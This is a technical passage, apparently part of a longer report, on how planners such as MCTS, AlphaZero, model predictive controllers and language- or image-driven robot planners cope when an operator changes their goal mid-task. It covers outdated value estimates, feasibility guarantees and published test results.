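Clearing the tree does not remove a learned value estimate. If a planner simulates $d$ steps with the new reward function and uses an old estimate for everything after them, a simulated run scores

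$$\sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \gamma^k R_{\text{new}}(s_k) + \gamma^d V_{\text{old}}(s_d)$$

where $V_{\text{old}}(s_d)$ is the total future reward that the planner would expect from the last simulated state under the old goal.

For example, let $\gamma = 0.95$ and $d = 10$, and suppose the old estimate is 2 points higher at the end of the left-hand route than at the end of the right-hand one. Since $0.95^{10}$ is about 0.60, the left-hand route has an advantage of about 1.2. The planner will choose the right-hand route only if its new discounted rewards within the ten steps exceed those on the left by more than 1.2, so a single reward of 1 would not be enough, even if the robot received it immediately.

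Running a thousand times as many simulations to the same depth leaves this threshold at 1.2. Searching deeper lowers it, to about 0.72 at 20 steps and 0.15 at 50. A discount factor closer to 1 raises it, to 1.8 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps. If the old goal's rewards were on a larger scale, for example 100 points per casualty when the new goal gives 1 point per fire, the leftover estimate can outweigh all the reward available under the new goal within the horizon.

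In the next two studies, researchers changed the environment rather than the goal. This makes learned values outdated in a different way than a goal change would, but the studies still show how well a search can use such values and correct for their errors.

### Policy-Augmented MCTS

Pettet, Zhang and colleagues, in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, start from the idea that good actions usually remain good after a small change. Their planner, Policy-Augmented MCTS or PA-MCTS, runs an ordinary search with an up-to-date simulation model and then chooses the action with the highest value of

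$$\alpha\, Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\, G(s,a)$$

Here $Q_{\text{old}}$ is the action value that a neural network learned before the change, $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, and $G$ is the value from the new search, whose tree contains none of the old values.

One of their four test problems is Cart Pole, in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The network learned with normal gravity, 9.8 m/s². The researchers then increased the gravity and updated the simulation model to match. The average scores, out of 2,500, were as follows.

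| Gravity (m/s²) | Old values only | New search only | AlphaZero | PA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 918 | 2,279 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |

At a gravity of 50, the old values are nearly useless by themselves, but combining them with a mediocre search gives a perfect score. Presumably they still contain useful information, such as which way the cart should move when the pole leans.

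Combining the old values with new search, as PA-MCTS does, doesn't help in every environment. In Cliff Walking, where an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, PA-MCTS did exactly as well as the new search alone after the experimenters changed the environment. In Lunar Lander, where a controller lands a spacecraft in the wind, it did no better than the old values alone. AlphaZero beat it in Cart Pole with pole masses of 1.2 kg (2,093 against 1,716) and 1.3 kg (1,346 against 904).

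Pettet and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the best action values can move:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\gamma\, \eta\, R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\eta$ bounds the change in the transition probabilities and $R$ is the largest possible reward. They acknowledge that this bound is loose. With their discount factor of 0.99, it comes to $9{,}900\,\eta R$, although no two values can differ by more than $200R$ in the first place. The bound therefore says something new only if $\eta$ is below about 0.02, whereas their own example of a lake that becomes slippery has an $\eta$ of 1.33.

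For a goal change, the corresponding limit is $D/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the largest change in any reward. If the operator replaces the goal completely, $D$ can be as large as the rewards themselves, and there is no reason to expect good actions to stay good. In the example with A and B, mixing the old values of 0.8 and 0.4 with the correct new values of 0.2 and 0.9 produces the wrong choice whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.64.

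But PA-MCTS would be very useful here because it adds the old values after the search, so an operator can remove them by setting $\alpha$ to 0. This also removes any help they still offered. In Cart Pole with normal gravity, the planner scored 846 without them instead of 2,500. The planner can also choose $\alpha$ by trying several settings in short simulations. The new reward function would score these simulations, so a low $\alpha$ should do best if the old values do harm. Trying the settings took 80 seconds in Cart Pole, while retraining took 430 seconds for the network that supplied the old values and 31,800 seconds, almost nine hours, for AlphaZero.

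All this assumes that somebody has given the planner a correct new model. *Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a planner that knows its environment has changed but not how, and that acts cautiously in unfamiliar states while it learns. A goal change that the operator announces is easier to handle in this respect, because the operator supplies the new reward function.

### AlphaZero in a changed maze

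AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, uses old estimates inside the search. Its neural network assigns a value $v(s)$ to each new node and a probability $\pi(a)$ to each action. The search then selects the action with the highest

$$\bar{Q}(a) + C\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a}$$

where $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the average value so far. An outdated network therefore misleads the search twice, as its values enter the averages and its probabilities determine which actions the search explores.

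Tamassia and Böhmer trained AlphaZero on a maze of 8 by 8 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the bottom right. Two horizontal walls stand in the way, each with a hole at its left or right end. After training, they moved the holes and gave the planner a correct model of the new maze. They compared the planners by discounted return, with $\gamma = 0.95$, over ten trained networks and ten test runs for each.

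Standard AlphaZero did worst when both holes moved to the opposite ends, and larger search budgets hardly helped. The researchers explain this with the example of an agent that keeps bumping into a door that used to be open. The network still gives the square in front of the door a high value, and bumping into the door carries no penalty. Only discounting lowers the simulated run's value, by 5 per cent per bump, so it takes 14 bumps in a row to halve it.

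Switching off the network's action probabilities improved results in some mazes, but they stayed far below those of the researchers' own method, Extra-Deep Planning. This suggests that the outdated values do more damage than the outdated probabilities. Extra-Deep Planning modifies AlphaZero by removing the exploration bonus, keeping the tree between steps, and banning simulated paths from returning to a state they have already visited. It beat standard AlphaZero in every maze and solved the reversed ones even with a small budget. Without the ban on loops, its score in the reversed mazes fell to almost zero at every budget tested. It also did worse without tree reuse, particularly with small budgets.

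The holes had moved before the test began, so every score in the tree came from the new maze and only the network was outdated. The test therefore doesn't show that keeping the tree helps after a goal change. Tamassia and Böhmer warn that reuse could be "even detrimental" if the environment keeps changing during a run, and changing the goal mid-run creates the same problem. Removing the exploration bonus would make it worse, because the planner in the example would then simulate A 1,600 times before B caught up, instead of 515 times.

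A moved goal is also harder to detect than a moved wall. Tamassia's *Change of Plans!* (2025), the master's thesis behind the maze study, develops ways to check whether learned values still agree with the simulation model's predictions. At a new wall, they disagree immediately, because the agent can't move to the square that the network rates highly. If the reward moves to a different corner instead, each step along the old route still earns nothing and leads to a square with a slightly higher value, so the values look consistent until a simulation reaches the old goal, where there is no longer a reward. A planner that checks only a few steps ahead could follow the old values most of the way across the maze.

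### Removing the old scores

The simplest remedy is to clear the tree when the goal changes. The planner then loses its warm start and has to make its next decision with a single budget of simulations. This loss matters little if most of the old simulations favoured the wrong action. Clearing the tree can also help an operator diagnose why a robot is still pursuing its old goal. If the robot switches to the new goal once the tree is empty, outdated scores probably caused the delay.

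A planner that isn't notified of the change can't clear its tree at the right moment, but it can limit how long it keeps old scores. Tamassia and Böhmer suggest discarding the tree after a fixed number of steps, though their purpose is to save memory. The decay factor that Soemers and colleagues use has a similar effect. Applying a factor of 0.6 once leaves the averages for A and B unchanged but lowers the number of simulations before the planner tries B from 515 to 243. If the planner applies the same factor before each of ten decisions, the old scores end up with 0.6 per cent of their original weight. However, the planner also loses useful results while the goal stays the same.

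Another option is to keep the simulated states and rescore them. The simulation model predicted these states without using the goal, so they remain valid after the change. The planner applies the new reward function to each stored run and recalculates the averages. Hoerger and Kurniawati (2020) designed a planner for robots that cannot observe their full situation. It stores simulated runs as sequences of states, actions, observations and rewards. A program with such records could replace only the rewards.

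In the example, rescoring immediately gives A an average of 0.2 and B 0.9. The table compares the remedies, with simulations counted from when the goal changes.

| Method | Before B is first tried | Until B has the higher value | Until B has the most visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep old averages | 515 | 614 | 1,631 |
| Decay them once by 0.6 | 243 | 322 | 847 |
| Bellman backup, no further choices | 1 | 1 | 603 |
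| Rescore stored runs | 0 | 0 | 601 |
| Clear the tree | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Rescoring requires memory for every simulated state, and it saves little time if the reward is slow to compute. The stored runs are also a biased sample. After trying B, the old search favoured actions that served the old goal, so the rescored average may be well below what B is worth to a planner that pursues the new goal from there. B might be valued at 0.5 rather than 0.9. New simulations can correct this, but the old runs will slow the correction, as before.

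### Value estimates that can change with the goal

An operator can avoid outdated value estimates by relying on the search alone or by retraining the estimates. Adapting an old solution is sometimes much faster than computing a new one. *Point-Based Policy Transformation* (2013) revised an existing policy to fit a changed problem and produced a good policy within minutes. The fastest offline planner of the time had not found one of similar quality after two hours, even when it started from the old policy. These results were preliminary, and a robot in the middle of a task may not be able to wait minutes for a new policy.

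A designer can also prepare for goal changes by training a value estimate that takes the goal as an input. The network learns $V(s,g)$, the expected future reward from state $s$ if the goal is $g$, instead of $V(s)$. For the maze, $g$ could be the square the agent has to reach, and the designer trains the network on many different target squares. When the operator later chooses a new target, the planner passes it to the same network, and every value it receives from then on refers to that target.

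Training on many goals takes more time and data than training on one, and the network is reliable only for goals similar to those it was trained on. A network trained on reaching any square cannot estimate the value of putting out fires, because no value of $g$ describes that goal. Even for a target square, its estimate may be badly wrong if the square is unusual. The planner also has to clear or rescore its tree, because the averages there include values for the previous $g$.

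Successor features deal with a different kind of goal change, in which the operator alters how much various outcomes matter. The designer first chooses a list of measurable features $\phi(s)$ and writes the reward as a weighted sum, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. The program then learns the discounted total of each feature that it can expect after an action:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \phi(s_k)\right]$$

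where $s_0$ is the state that the action leads to, and the robot follows the policy $\pi$ from there. The value of the action is $\psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w$. When the goal changes, the operator replaces the weights $w$, and the new values follow from a multiplication without any further training.

Suppose the two features are casualties delivered and fires put out. At a fork, a robot with a policy for rescuing casualties expects discounted totals of (4, 1) if it goes left and (1, 3) if it goes right. With the old weights (1, 0), left is worth 4 and right is worth 1. The operator changes the weights to (0, 1), so only fires count. Left is now worth 1 and right is worth 3, so the robot goes right.

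These totals describe only what the *old* policy would do after the fork. Suppose a storeroom is burning at the far end of the left corridor. The rescue policy never gets there, because it turns back as soon as it finds a casualty. A firefighting policy would achieve a discounted total of 8 on the left and 5 on the right, so the robot should have gone left. Successor features correctly give the number of fires the rescue policy would put out, but not what a better policy could do.

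One way to reduce this problem is to store successor features for several policies and use the highest value that any of them gives for each action. Another is to use successor features only at the end of a search, in place of $V_{\text{old}}$. The search plans the first $d$ steps for the new goal, and the estimate assumes that the robot returns to its old policy afterwards. If the successor features are accurate, this estimate can be too low but never too high, because the robot could achieve it by following the old policy. Unlike $V_{\text{old}}$, it therefore cannot lead the robot to a place that is worthless under the new goal.

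The operator can also keep a safety limit by leaving its weight unchanged. For example, if one feature counts entries into dangerous areas, the operator can keep its negative weight while changing the weights for casualties and fires. But the operator can only weight features that the designer included from the start, just as a reward function can only use what the state records.

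## Predictive controllers given a new set point

A planner can break a safety limit even if its safety weight is unchanged, because a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. Engineers who control chemical plants and vehicles often use model predictive control (MPC), a form of online planning that keeps limits out of this trade-off by treating them as hard constraints. Among the input sequences that satisfy these constraints, MPC looks for the one that best meets its objective over a finite horizon. The controller applies only the first input before it plans again. Its goal is usually a set point, a value that the system should reach and hold, though some robots use the same kind of controller to pursue goals given in words or pictures.

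When its set point changes, a predictive controller with hard constraints may have no plan that satisfies them, whereas an MCTS planner always has some action to take, even if it is a bad one.

### A cart with six seconds to stop

Suppose a cart runs on a straight track. Once a second, the controller chooses an acceleration $u$ between −1 and 1 metres per second squared. The position $p$ and speed $v$ then change as follows:

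$$p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k + \tfrac{1}{2}u_k, \qquad v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k$$

Before each choice, the controller plans six seconds ahead by solving

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_5} \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[(p_k - r)^2 + v_k^2 + u_k^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad -1 \le u_k \le 1,\;\; p_6 = r,\;\; v_6 = 0$$

where $r$ is the target. The last two conditions require every plan to end with the cart at rest on its target. They are there because a six-second plan could otherwise look cheap and leave the cart going too fast to stop in the seventh second. The six seconds start afresh with each decision.

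A cart that starts from rest gets furthest by accelerating for three seconds and braking for three.

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration chosen | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | – |
| Speed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 7 | 8.5 | 9 |

This is the only valid plan if the target is at 9 metres. If the operator moves the target to 10 metres before the cart sets off, no valid plan exists and the controller has no input to apply.

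The same change does no harm one second later. By then the cart is moving at 1 metre per second and can stop anywhere up to 12 metres. After three seconds of acceleration, it can stop within the next six seconds at any point between 7 and 20 metres. A target of 10 metres is then easy to reach, but a target of 6 metres is impossible, even though it is closer. An operator therefore can't tell from the size of a change whether the controller can handle it.

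### Why the usual proof fails

A controller is recursively feasible if having a valid plan now guarantees it will have one at the next step. The standard proof builds the next plan from the current one. After the cart carries out the first acceleration in the table, the remaining five still bring it to rest at 9 metres. Adding a sixth acceleration of 0 keeps it there. This gives a valid plan for the next six seconds, though perhaps not the optimal one.

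The proof works only if the old plan ends where the new plan has to end. Once the target is at 10, the extended plan still obeys the acceleration limits, but it ends at 9 and so violates $p_6 = r$.

Many controllers use a less strict condition, requiring only that the plan end in a terminal set, a region around the target from which a simple feedback rule can keep the system within its limits. This allows more plans, but the region is specific to one target. Krupa, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive control for tracking using artificial references*, note that the controller has to recompute the region when the target changes. This can require a lot of computation, and there may still be no valid plan afterwards.

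One fallback is to continue the old plan, which is at least safe. This would work in the example, since the target of 10 metres comes within reach after a second. But a new target at 30 metres would never come within reach, because the cart cannot stop beyond 21 metres within six seconds from any point on the old plan. The cart would come to rest at 9 metres and stay there.

Engineers had several other remedies by 2008. They could design a controller in advance for each target on a short list, add a filter that passes a large target change from the operator to the controller gradually, or switch to a recovery mode until a valid plan exists again.

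### An intermediate target

Limon, Alvarado and colleagues (2008), in *MPC for tracking piecewise constant references for constrained linear systems*, let the controller choose a target of its own. Each plan has to end at this intermediate target, and the controller pays a penalty for its distance from the real one. For the cart, the problem becomes

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_5,\;s} \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[(p_k - s)^2 + v_k^2 + u_k^2\right] + T(s - r)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad -1 \le u_k \le 1,\;\; p_6 = s,\;\; v_6 = 0$$

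where $s$ is the intermediate target and $T$ is the weight of the penalty. The real target $r$ now appears only in the cost. The operator can change it to any number without making a single plan invalid.

This is a simplified version that Krupa and colleagues describe as common. In the original, the plan may end in a terminal set that depends on the intermediate target, and the cost includes a term for the remaining distance.

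With the proof repaired, the controller can always extend its old plan as before and keep its old intermediate target. If the cart is moving at 3 metres per second towards 9 metres when the operator changes the target to 6 metres, stopping at 9 remains a valid plan. The controller can also choose any intermediate target down to 7 metres and move on to 6 later. Either way, the cart first runs on to at least 9 metres, because no controller could stop it in less than 4.5 metres.

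The weight $T$ determines how close the intermediate target is to the real one. With the cart at rest at 0 and the real target at 10, the controller chooses 9, the furthest point it can reach, if $T$ is at least 32. If $T$ is smaller, it chooses a point short of 9, because the shorter journey lowers the objective by more than the extra distance from the real target raises it.

### The theorem and its assumptions

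The theorem of Limon and colleagues applies to linear systems, $x^+ = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input and $x^+$ is the next state. It assumes that:

- some feedback rule can stabilise the system;
- the limits on states and inputs form a bounded, convex region with flat sides and the origin in its interior;
- the weights for the state, the input and the distance between the two targets are all positive definite, so every deviation costs something;
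- the terminal cost and terminal set match a stabilising feedback rule.

If the model predicts the system exactly, the controller has a valid plan at the start, and the target is an admissible resting state, the system approaches the target and never breaks a limit. "Admissible" excludes a thin margin at the edge of the limits. The designer can make this margin as small as desired.

The proof of convergence first shows that, while the real target is fixed, the total cost falls at every step by at least the weighted squared distance between the system and its intermediate target. Since the cost can't be negative, this distance must shrink to zero.

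The second part of the proof shows that the system cannot settle at an intermediate target other than the real one. Suppose the cart is at rest at 9, the real target is 10 and $T$ is 100. Moving the intermediate target forward by 0.1 metres lowers the penalty from 100 to 81, while travelling that distance adds at most about 0.03 to the cost. For small moves, the saving is proportional to the distance moved and the travel cost is proportional to its square, so a small enough move always lowers the total cost.

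Applying the theorem to the cart requires limits on its position and speed, because acceleration limits alone do not bound the region. Suppose the track runs from −50 to 50 metres and the cart's top speed is 5 metres per second. The cart is at rest at 0, $T$ is 100, and the operator moves the target from 9 to 30 metres. In its first five decisions, the controller sets intermediate targets of 9, 12, 16, 20 and 25 metres, each the furthest point at which the cart can stop in time. After five seconds the cart is at 12.5 metres, moving at its top speed, and can reach 30.

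If the operator asks for 60 metres, beyond the end of the track, the cart stops at the nearest point the controller allows. With a margin of 1 per cent, this is 49.5 metres.

Limon and colleagues tested their controller on a similar simulated system with position limits of ±5, a margin of 1 per cent and a horizon of three steps. They set the target to 4.95, then to −5.5, which is outside the limits, and then to 2. The system reached 4.95, settled at the admissible point closest to −5.5, and then reached 2. The jump from 4.95 to −5.5 was much further than the system could travel in three steps, so it tested the intermediate target.

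The theorem guarantees recovery and safety but doesn't bound how long recovery takes. If the operator keeps moving the target, the system will stay within its limits but may never reach any target. The intermediate target can also slow the system down, because the controller may aim slightly short of a real target it could already reach. A larger $T$ reduces this loss. Krupa and colleagues explain that a penalty proportional to the distance, rather than to its square, can remove the loss near the target if the penalty's weight is large enough.

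### Nonlinear systems and imperfect models

*Nonlinear MPC for Tracking Piece-Wise Constant Reference Signals* (Limon, Ferramosca and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to nonlinear systems. *Robust tracking MPC for perturbed nonlinear systems* (Polver, Limon and colleagues, 2025) extended it to handle unknown disturbances, as long as the designer knows how large they can be. The controller plans with a model without disturbances but keeps a safety margin that grows with each step it looks ahead.

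The guarantee is slightly weaker than in the linear case. The system never breaks a limit, whatever the new set point, but it ends up in a region around the best reachable target instead of exactly on it. The theorem requires ten assumptions, including that the set points available to the controller form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. If the possible resting states fall into separate regions, the designer has to choose one and give up the others.

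Polver and colleagues tested the controller on a simulation of four connected water tanks, where it set the flow of two pumps to control the water levels in two of the tanks. The valves that divide the flow behaved slightly differently from the model. To allow for this, the planned level in the first tank had to stay 1.9 millimetres inside its limits one step ahead and 9.4 millimetres four steps ahead. The researchers ran 100 simulations with different valve errors and changed the set point three times in each, including to levels that the tanks could not hold. The controller kept to the limits in every run. However, the valve error stayed constant within each run. The theorem also covers errors that vary from step to step, so the simulations did not test the hardest cases it allows.

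Obstacles make the set of possible resting positions non-convex. A robot that measures its distance from the target in a straight line may stop behind a wall, because every small move of its intermediate target increases that distance. Krupa and colleagues describe a version that uses the length of the shortest permitted path instead, so the robot converges to the target as long as such a path exists. The robot would obey its limits in both cases, so checking for broken limits wouldn't show that it had stopped pursuing its new goal.

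With a learned model, the guarantee depends on how well the model matches the real system. In *Recurrent neural network-based robust control systems with regional properties*, Ravasio, La Bella and colleagues (2025) model the plant as a recurrent neural network with bounded disturbances and measurement noise. They prove that their controller continues to have valid plans and brings the output close to a constant set point. When they tested it in a simulation of controlling a liquid's acidity, they kept each change of set point within a precomputed set of allowed changes. An operator who wanted a larger change would presumably have to make it in stages.

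*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (2025) presents a method that computes, before the system runs, a set of permitted states from which some allowed input will always keep the system in the set. For the cart, this would be roughly all the combinations of position and speed from which it can still brake before the end of the track. The set doesn't depend on the target, so an operator can keep it when the target changes. It guarantees that the system can stay safe, but not that it will reach the new target. The calculation uses the neural network's predictions, so the real system could still leave the set if those predictions are wrong.

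Other researchers learn the model with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) reviews this work and handles safety with chance constraints, which cap only the probability of breaking a limit. A controller with these constraints can occasionally break a limit and still meet its specification, before and after a goal change.

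### Constraints that depend on the goal

The standard cart controller already had constraints separate from its cost, but a change of target still left it without a plan. The cause was the requirement to end at rest on the target, not the limits on acceleration. That requirement was meant to ensure that the cart could always stop, but it tied this protection to one particular goal. With the intermediate target, the cart must still be able to stop, but not at any particular place.

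Some controllers can't make this separation because their constraints limit the distance from the goal. *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026) keeps the tracking error, the difference between the output and the reference signal, within a band around zero. Its proof that a valid plan will continue to exist assumes that the error is inside the band at the start of each planning step. If an operator suddenly moved the reference by more than the width of the band, the error could immediately fall outside it, and the proof would no longer apply.

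In *Output Consensus on Periodic References for Constrained Multi-agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, several systems must converge on a common reference, and each system's reference keeps changing until they do. Each controller still has a valid plan at every step because it follows an artificial reference and its constraints do not depend on the changing reference.

Engineers can also avoid an empty set of plans by using soft constraints, which allow the controller to break a limit at a penalty. Krupa and colleagues call this a common practical solution. However, the controller then trades the limit off against the goal. Replacing a terminal constraint with a terminal cost has the same drawback. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a cost can penalise an unsafe final state but can't exclude it.

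Even with separate constraints, the guarantee covers only the kinds of change that the designer prepared for. Krupa and colleagues describe a controller for repeating movements that accepts any new movement that repeats after the same number of steps as the old one. In another version, the operator changes the cost of running the system, for example because energy prices have risen, and the controller calculates the best operating point. It still has valid plans after such a change, but it is proven to reach the new operating point only if that point lies strictly inside the limits.

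None of these guarantees covers a change to the limits, although a new goal may well require one. Suppose the cart has been carrying boxes at 3 metres per second, and the operator now wants it to carry an open tank of acid at no more than 1 metre per second. A controller that imposes the new limit immediately has no valid plan, with or without an intermediate target, because the cart will still be moving at 2 metres per second after one second of braking. The designer would have to phase in the new limit or require the cart to slow down before it accepts the new task.

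## Robots given new goals in words and pictures while they move

An operator can give a cart a new target by typing a number, but a goal like "put the apple in the drawer" is harder to express as a number, so researchers have built planners that accept a sentence or a photograph. The two systems described here use predictive control, but without the guarantees that come with an accurate model and hard constraints.

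A sentence or photograph has to be turned into a score before a planner can use it as a goal. The robot may then fail at the new goal because the score doesn't match what the person wanted, because the planner doesn't find the behaviour that scores best, or because the world model (a simulation model, usually learned) predicts badly in the situations the new goal leads to.

### From a sentence to a reward function

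Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, connected the language model GPT-4 to an online planner. GPT-4 doesn't choose any movements. It sets the terms of a reward function:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Each $r_i$ measures how far one quantity, such as the height of the robot's torso, is from its target $\psi_i$. The function $n_i$ turns this difference into a penalty, which is zero when the robot meets the target, and $w_i$ is the penalty's weight. The researchers wrote the list of terms and chose default weights. GPT-4 sets the targets and can switch terms off.

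The translation takes two steps. GPT-4 first fills in a template that describes the desired motion, with details such as the angle of the torso and the height of each foot. Given a second prompt, it then turns this description into a short program that sets the reward terms. The prompts instruct it to use its best judgement when it is unsure of a value, so it guesses rather than asking the person.

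*Predictive Sampling* (Howell, Gileadi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the planner, MuJoCo MPC, as open-source software for real-time predictive control based on the physics simulator MuJoCo. One of its planning methods, also called Predictive Sampling, makes random variations of its current plan, simulates them all and continues with the best. It keeps no averages from earlier simulations. After a goal change, the planner still starts from the old plan but immediately rescores it with the new reward function.

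### A moonwalk and its correction

In one demonstration, a person taught a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk in four instructions. The first was to stand upright on its back feet like a human. As Yu and colleagues show, GPT-4's program set a torso height of 0.65 metres and a pitch of 90 degrees. On all fours, the robot's torso is level and about 0.3 metres up. With the default weights of 1.0 for height and 0.6 for pitch, and squared differences, these two terms give a penalty of

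$$1.0 \times (0.3 - 0.65)^2 + 0.6 \times (0 - 1.57)^2 \approx 0.12 + 1.48 = 1.60$$

The penalty falls to zero as the robot stands up. The second instruction was that the front paws didn't need to stay at a certain height, so GPT-4 removed the terms for paw height.

In the third instruction, the person asked for a moonwalk. GPT-4 set a backward speed of 0.2 metres per second but also made the back feet swing backward. The person explained that in a moonwalk the feet should swing as if they were moving forward, and asked for a speed of 0.5 metres per second. GPT-4 then changed the target velocity from −0.2 to −0.5 and the swing of the back feet from −0.2 to +0.2. The mistake was in GPT-4's translation of the instruction, and the person corrected it with one sentence, without changing the planner or the simulation model.

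The person did not say how important the new speed was compared with staying upright. With the default weight of 0.1, missing the new speed by 0.3 metres per second adds a penalty of 0.009, the same as leaning about 7 degrees from the vertical. If walking faster makes the robot lean more than that, the planner is unlikely to speed it up.

GPT-4 also had to select which parts of the old goal to keep. It could clear all reward terms when it classified an instruction as a new task. Otherwise, the old terms remained until it overwrote them. In the moonwalk demonstration it cleared them every time, so each new program had to set the upright posture again.

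Clearing the reward terms can delete a requirement the person still wants. In another demonstration, a person told a robot hand to open a drawer, put an apple inside while keeping the drawer open, let go and move away, and finally close the drawer. GPT-4 again cleared the reward each time. Its second program restored the term for an open drawer. Its third contained only a term for moving the hand to its rest position, so the reward no longer required the drawer to stay open or the apple to stay inside. This was harmless because neither was likely to move by itself. But GPT-4 would have to repeat a standing instruction, such as to keep a glass upright, in every new program.

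### Success rates from 2023

Yu and colleagues tested the system on 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a five-fingered hand. For each task, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and the researchers ran each one 50 times. The system reliably solved 90 per cent of the tasks, compared with 50 per cent for the baseline, Code-as-Policies. In Code-as-Policies, the language model combines ready-made skills, such as walking or closing the hand. The baseline did well where these skills fitted the task but failed at new kinds of movement.

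Only two of the 17 tasks included a follow-up instruction, so the results mostly measure how well the system handles its first goal. The moonwalk and the drawer were demonstrations without success rates. On a real arm, the system picked up an apple in 7 of 10 attempts, picked up a cube in 7 and opened a drawer in 8.

These figures are now of historical interest, because much stronger language models have replaced GPT-4. Later, in *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues had the language model write the whole reward function instead of filling in a fixed list of terms. This allows a wider range of goals, but they use the reward function to train a policy, so a new goal requires more training. Other researchers have kept planning online and improved the planners. Newer software includes Hydrax, which runs this kind of planning on graphics processors, and Judo. *Do My Samples Help?* (2026) studies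 how such planners should divide their computing budget when a real robot handles objects.

### Goals given as pictures

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a system developed at Meta that takes a photograph of the desired result as its goal. It plans with a learned world model that has two parts. An encoder, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, turns a camera image into 360,448 numbers. A predictor, trained on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, takes the current encoding, the arm's position and an action, and predicts the encoding of the next image. The robot videos had no labels for tasks, rewards or success, so neither part contains a particular goal.

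The planner looks for the actions $\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_T$ with the lowest "energy":

$$\mathcal{E} = \lVert P(\hat a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $s_k$ is the state of the arm, $z_k$ is the encoding of the current image, $P(\cdot)$ is the predicted encoding after $T$ actions, and $z_g$ is the encoding of the goal image. The bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences between the two encodings.

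To minimise the energy, the planner draws random actions from a normal distribution, keeps the ones with the lowest energy, fits a new distribution to them and repeats. In the timed tests, it drew 800 samples in each of ten rounds and planned one action ahead. The search for the next action starts again from the original distribution.

The planner carries no scores or plans over from one action to the next, so an operator can completely change the goal by replacing $z_g$. But choosing each action was slow, taking 16 seconds on one graphics card.

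### Switching pictures within a task

To pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the robot received three goal images. The first showed the object in the gripper, the second showed it near its destination, and the third showed it in place. The planner used the first image as its goal for 4 actions, the second for 10 and the third for 4. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so planning all 18 took almost five minutes.

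The planner switches goal images after a fixed number of actions, so it moves on to the second image after four actions even if the gripper has missed the cup. It is then unlikely to go back for the cup, because it looks only one action ahead and approaching the cup may not make the resulting image look more like the new goal.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC on robot arms in two laboratories, without collecting any training data there. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded actions. The table shows each success rate over 20 attempts.

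| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Reach a position while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Reach a position while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up and place a box | 65 | 10 |

Strangely, V-JEPA 2-AC picked up and placed the box in 13 of 20 attempts but grasped it in only 5 of 20 when grasping was the whole task. Chance seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. The two tests used different numbers of goal images and may have had different criteria for success, so combining their rates to predict success on a new sequence of goals would be risky.

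The experimenters also chose all three images in advance, as steps towards one result. This is closer to a queue of goals than to an operator changing their mind. A harder test would be to wait until the robot has carried the cup halfway and then show it an image of the cup back where it started. The planner should be able to switch, since it stores nothing from the old goal, but these experiments did not test this.

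*World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC controls real robot arms without any task-specific training or reward. This makes it easy to give a robot a new goal, but the robot often fails to achieve it.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose a robot receives a new goal and does $b$, but a person can demonstrate a better behaviour $g$ that the robot could have chosen. Let $J$ be the score that the reward function gives to what actually happens, and $\hat J$ the score that the planner's model predicts. Comparing these scores for $b$ and $g$ shows why the robot did not choose $g$.

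| Real scores | Predicted scores | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| $J(g) \le J(b)$ | any | wrong reward |
| $J(g) > J(b)$ | $\hat J(g) > \hat J(b)$ | planner did not find $g$ |
| $J(g) > J(b)$ | $\hat J(g) \le \hat J(b)$ | poor world model |

The first moonwalk program had the wrong reward, because swinging the feet correctly would have lowered the robot's score.

When Yu and colleagues left out the step in which GPT-4 describes the motion, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for an open drawer but not for moving the hand to the handle. Every plan that misses the handle then gets the same score, even though the reward ranks an open drawer above a closed one and the simulator can predict that pulling the handle opens it. If one random variation in 10,000 pulls the handle, a planner that tries 100 variations at a time finds one about once in 100 planning steps.

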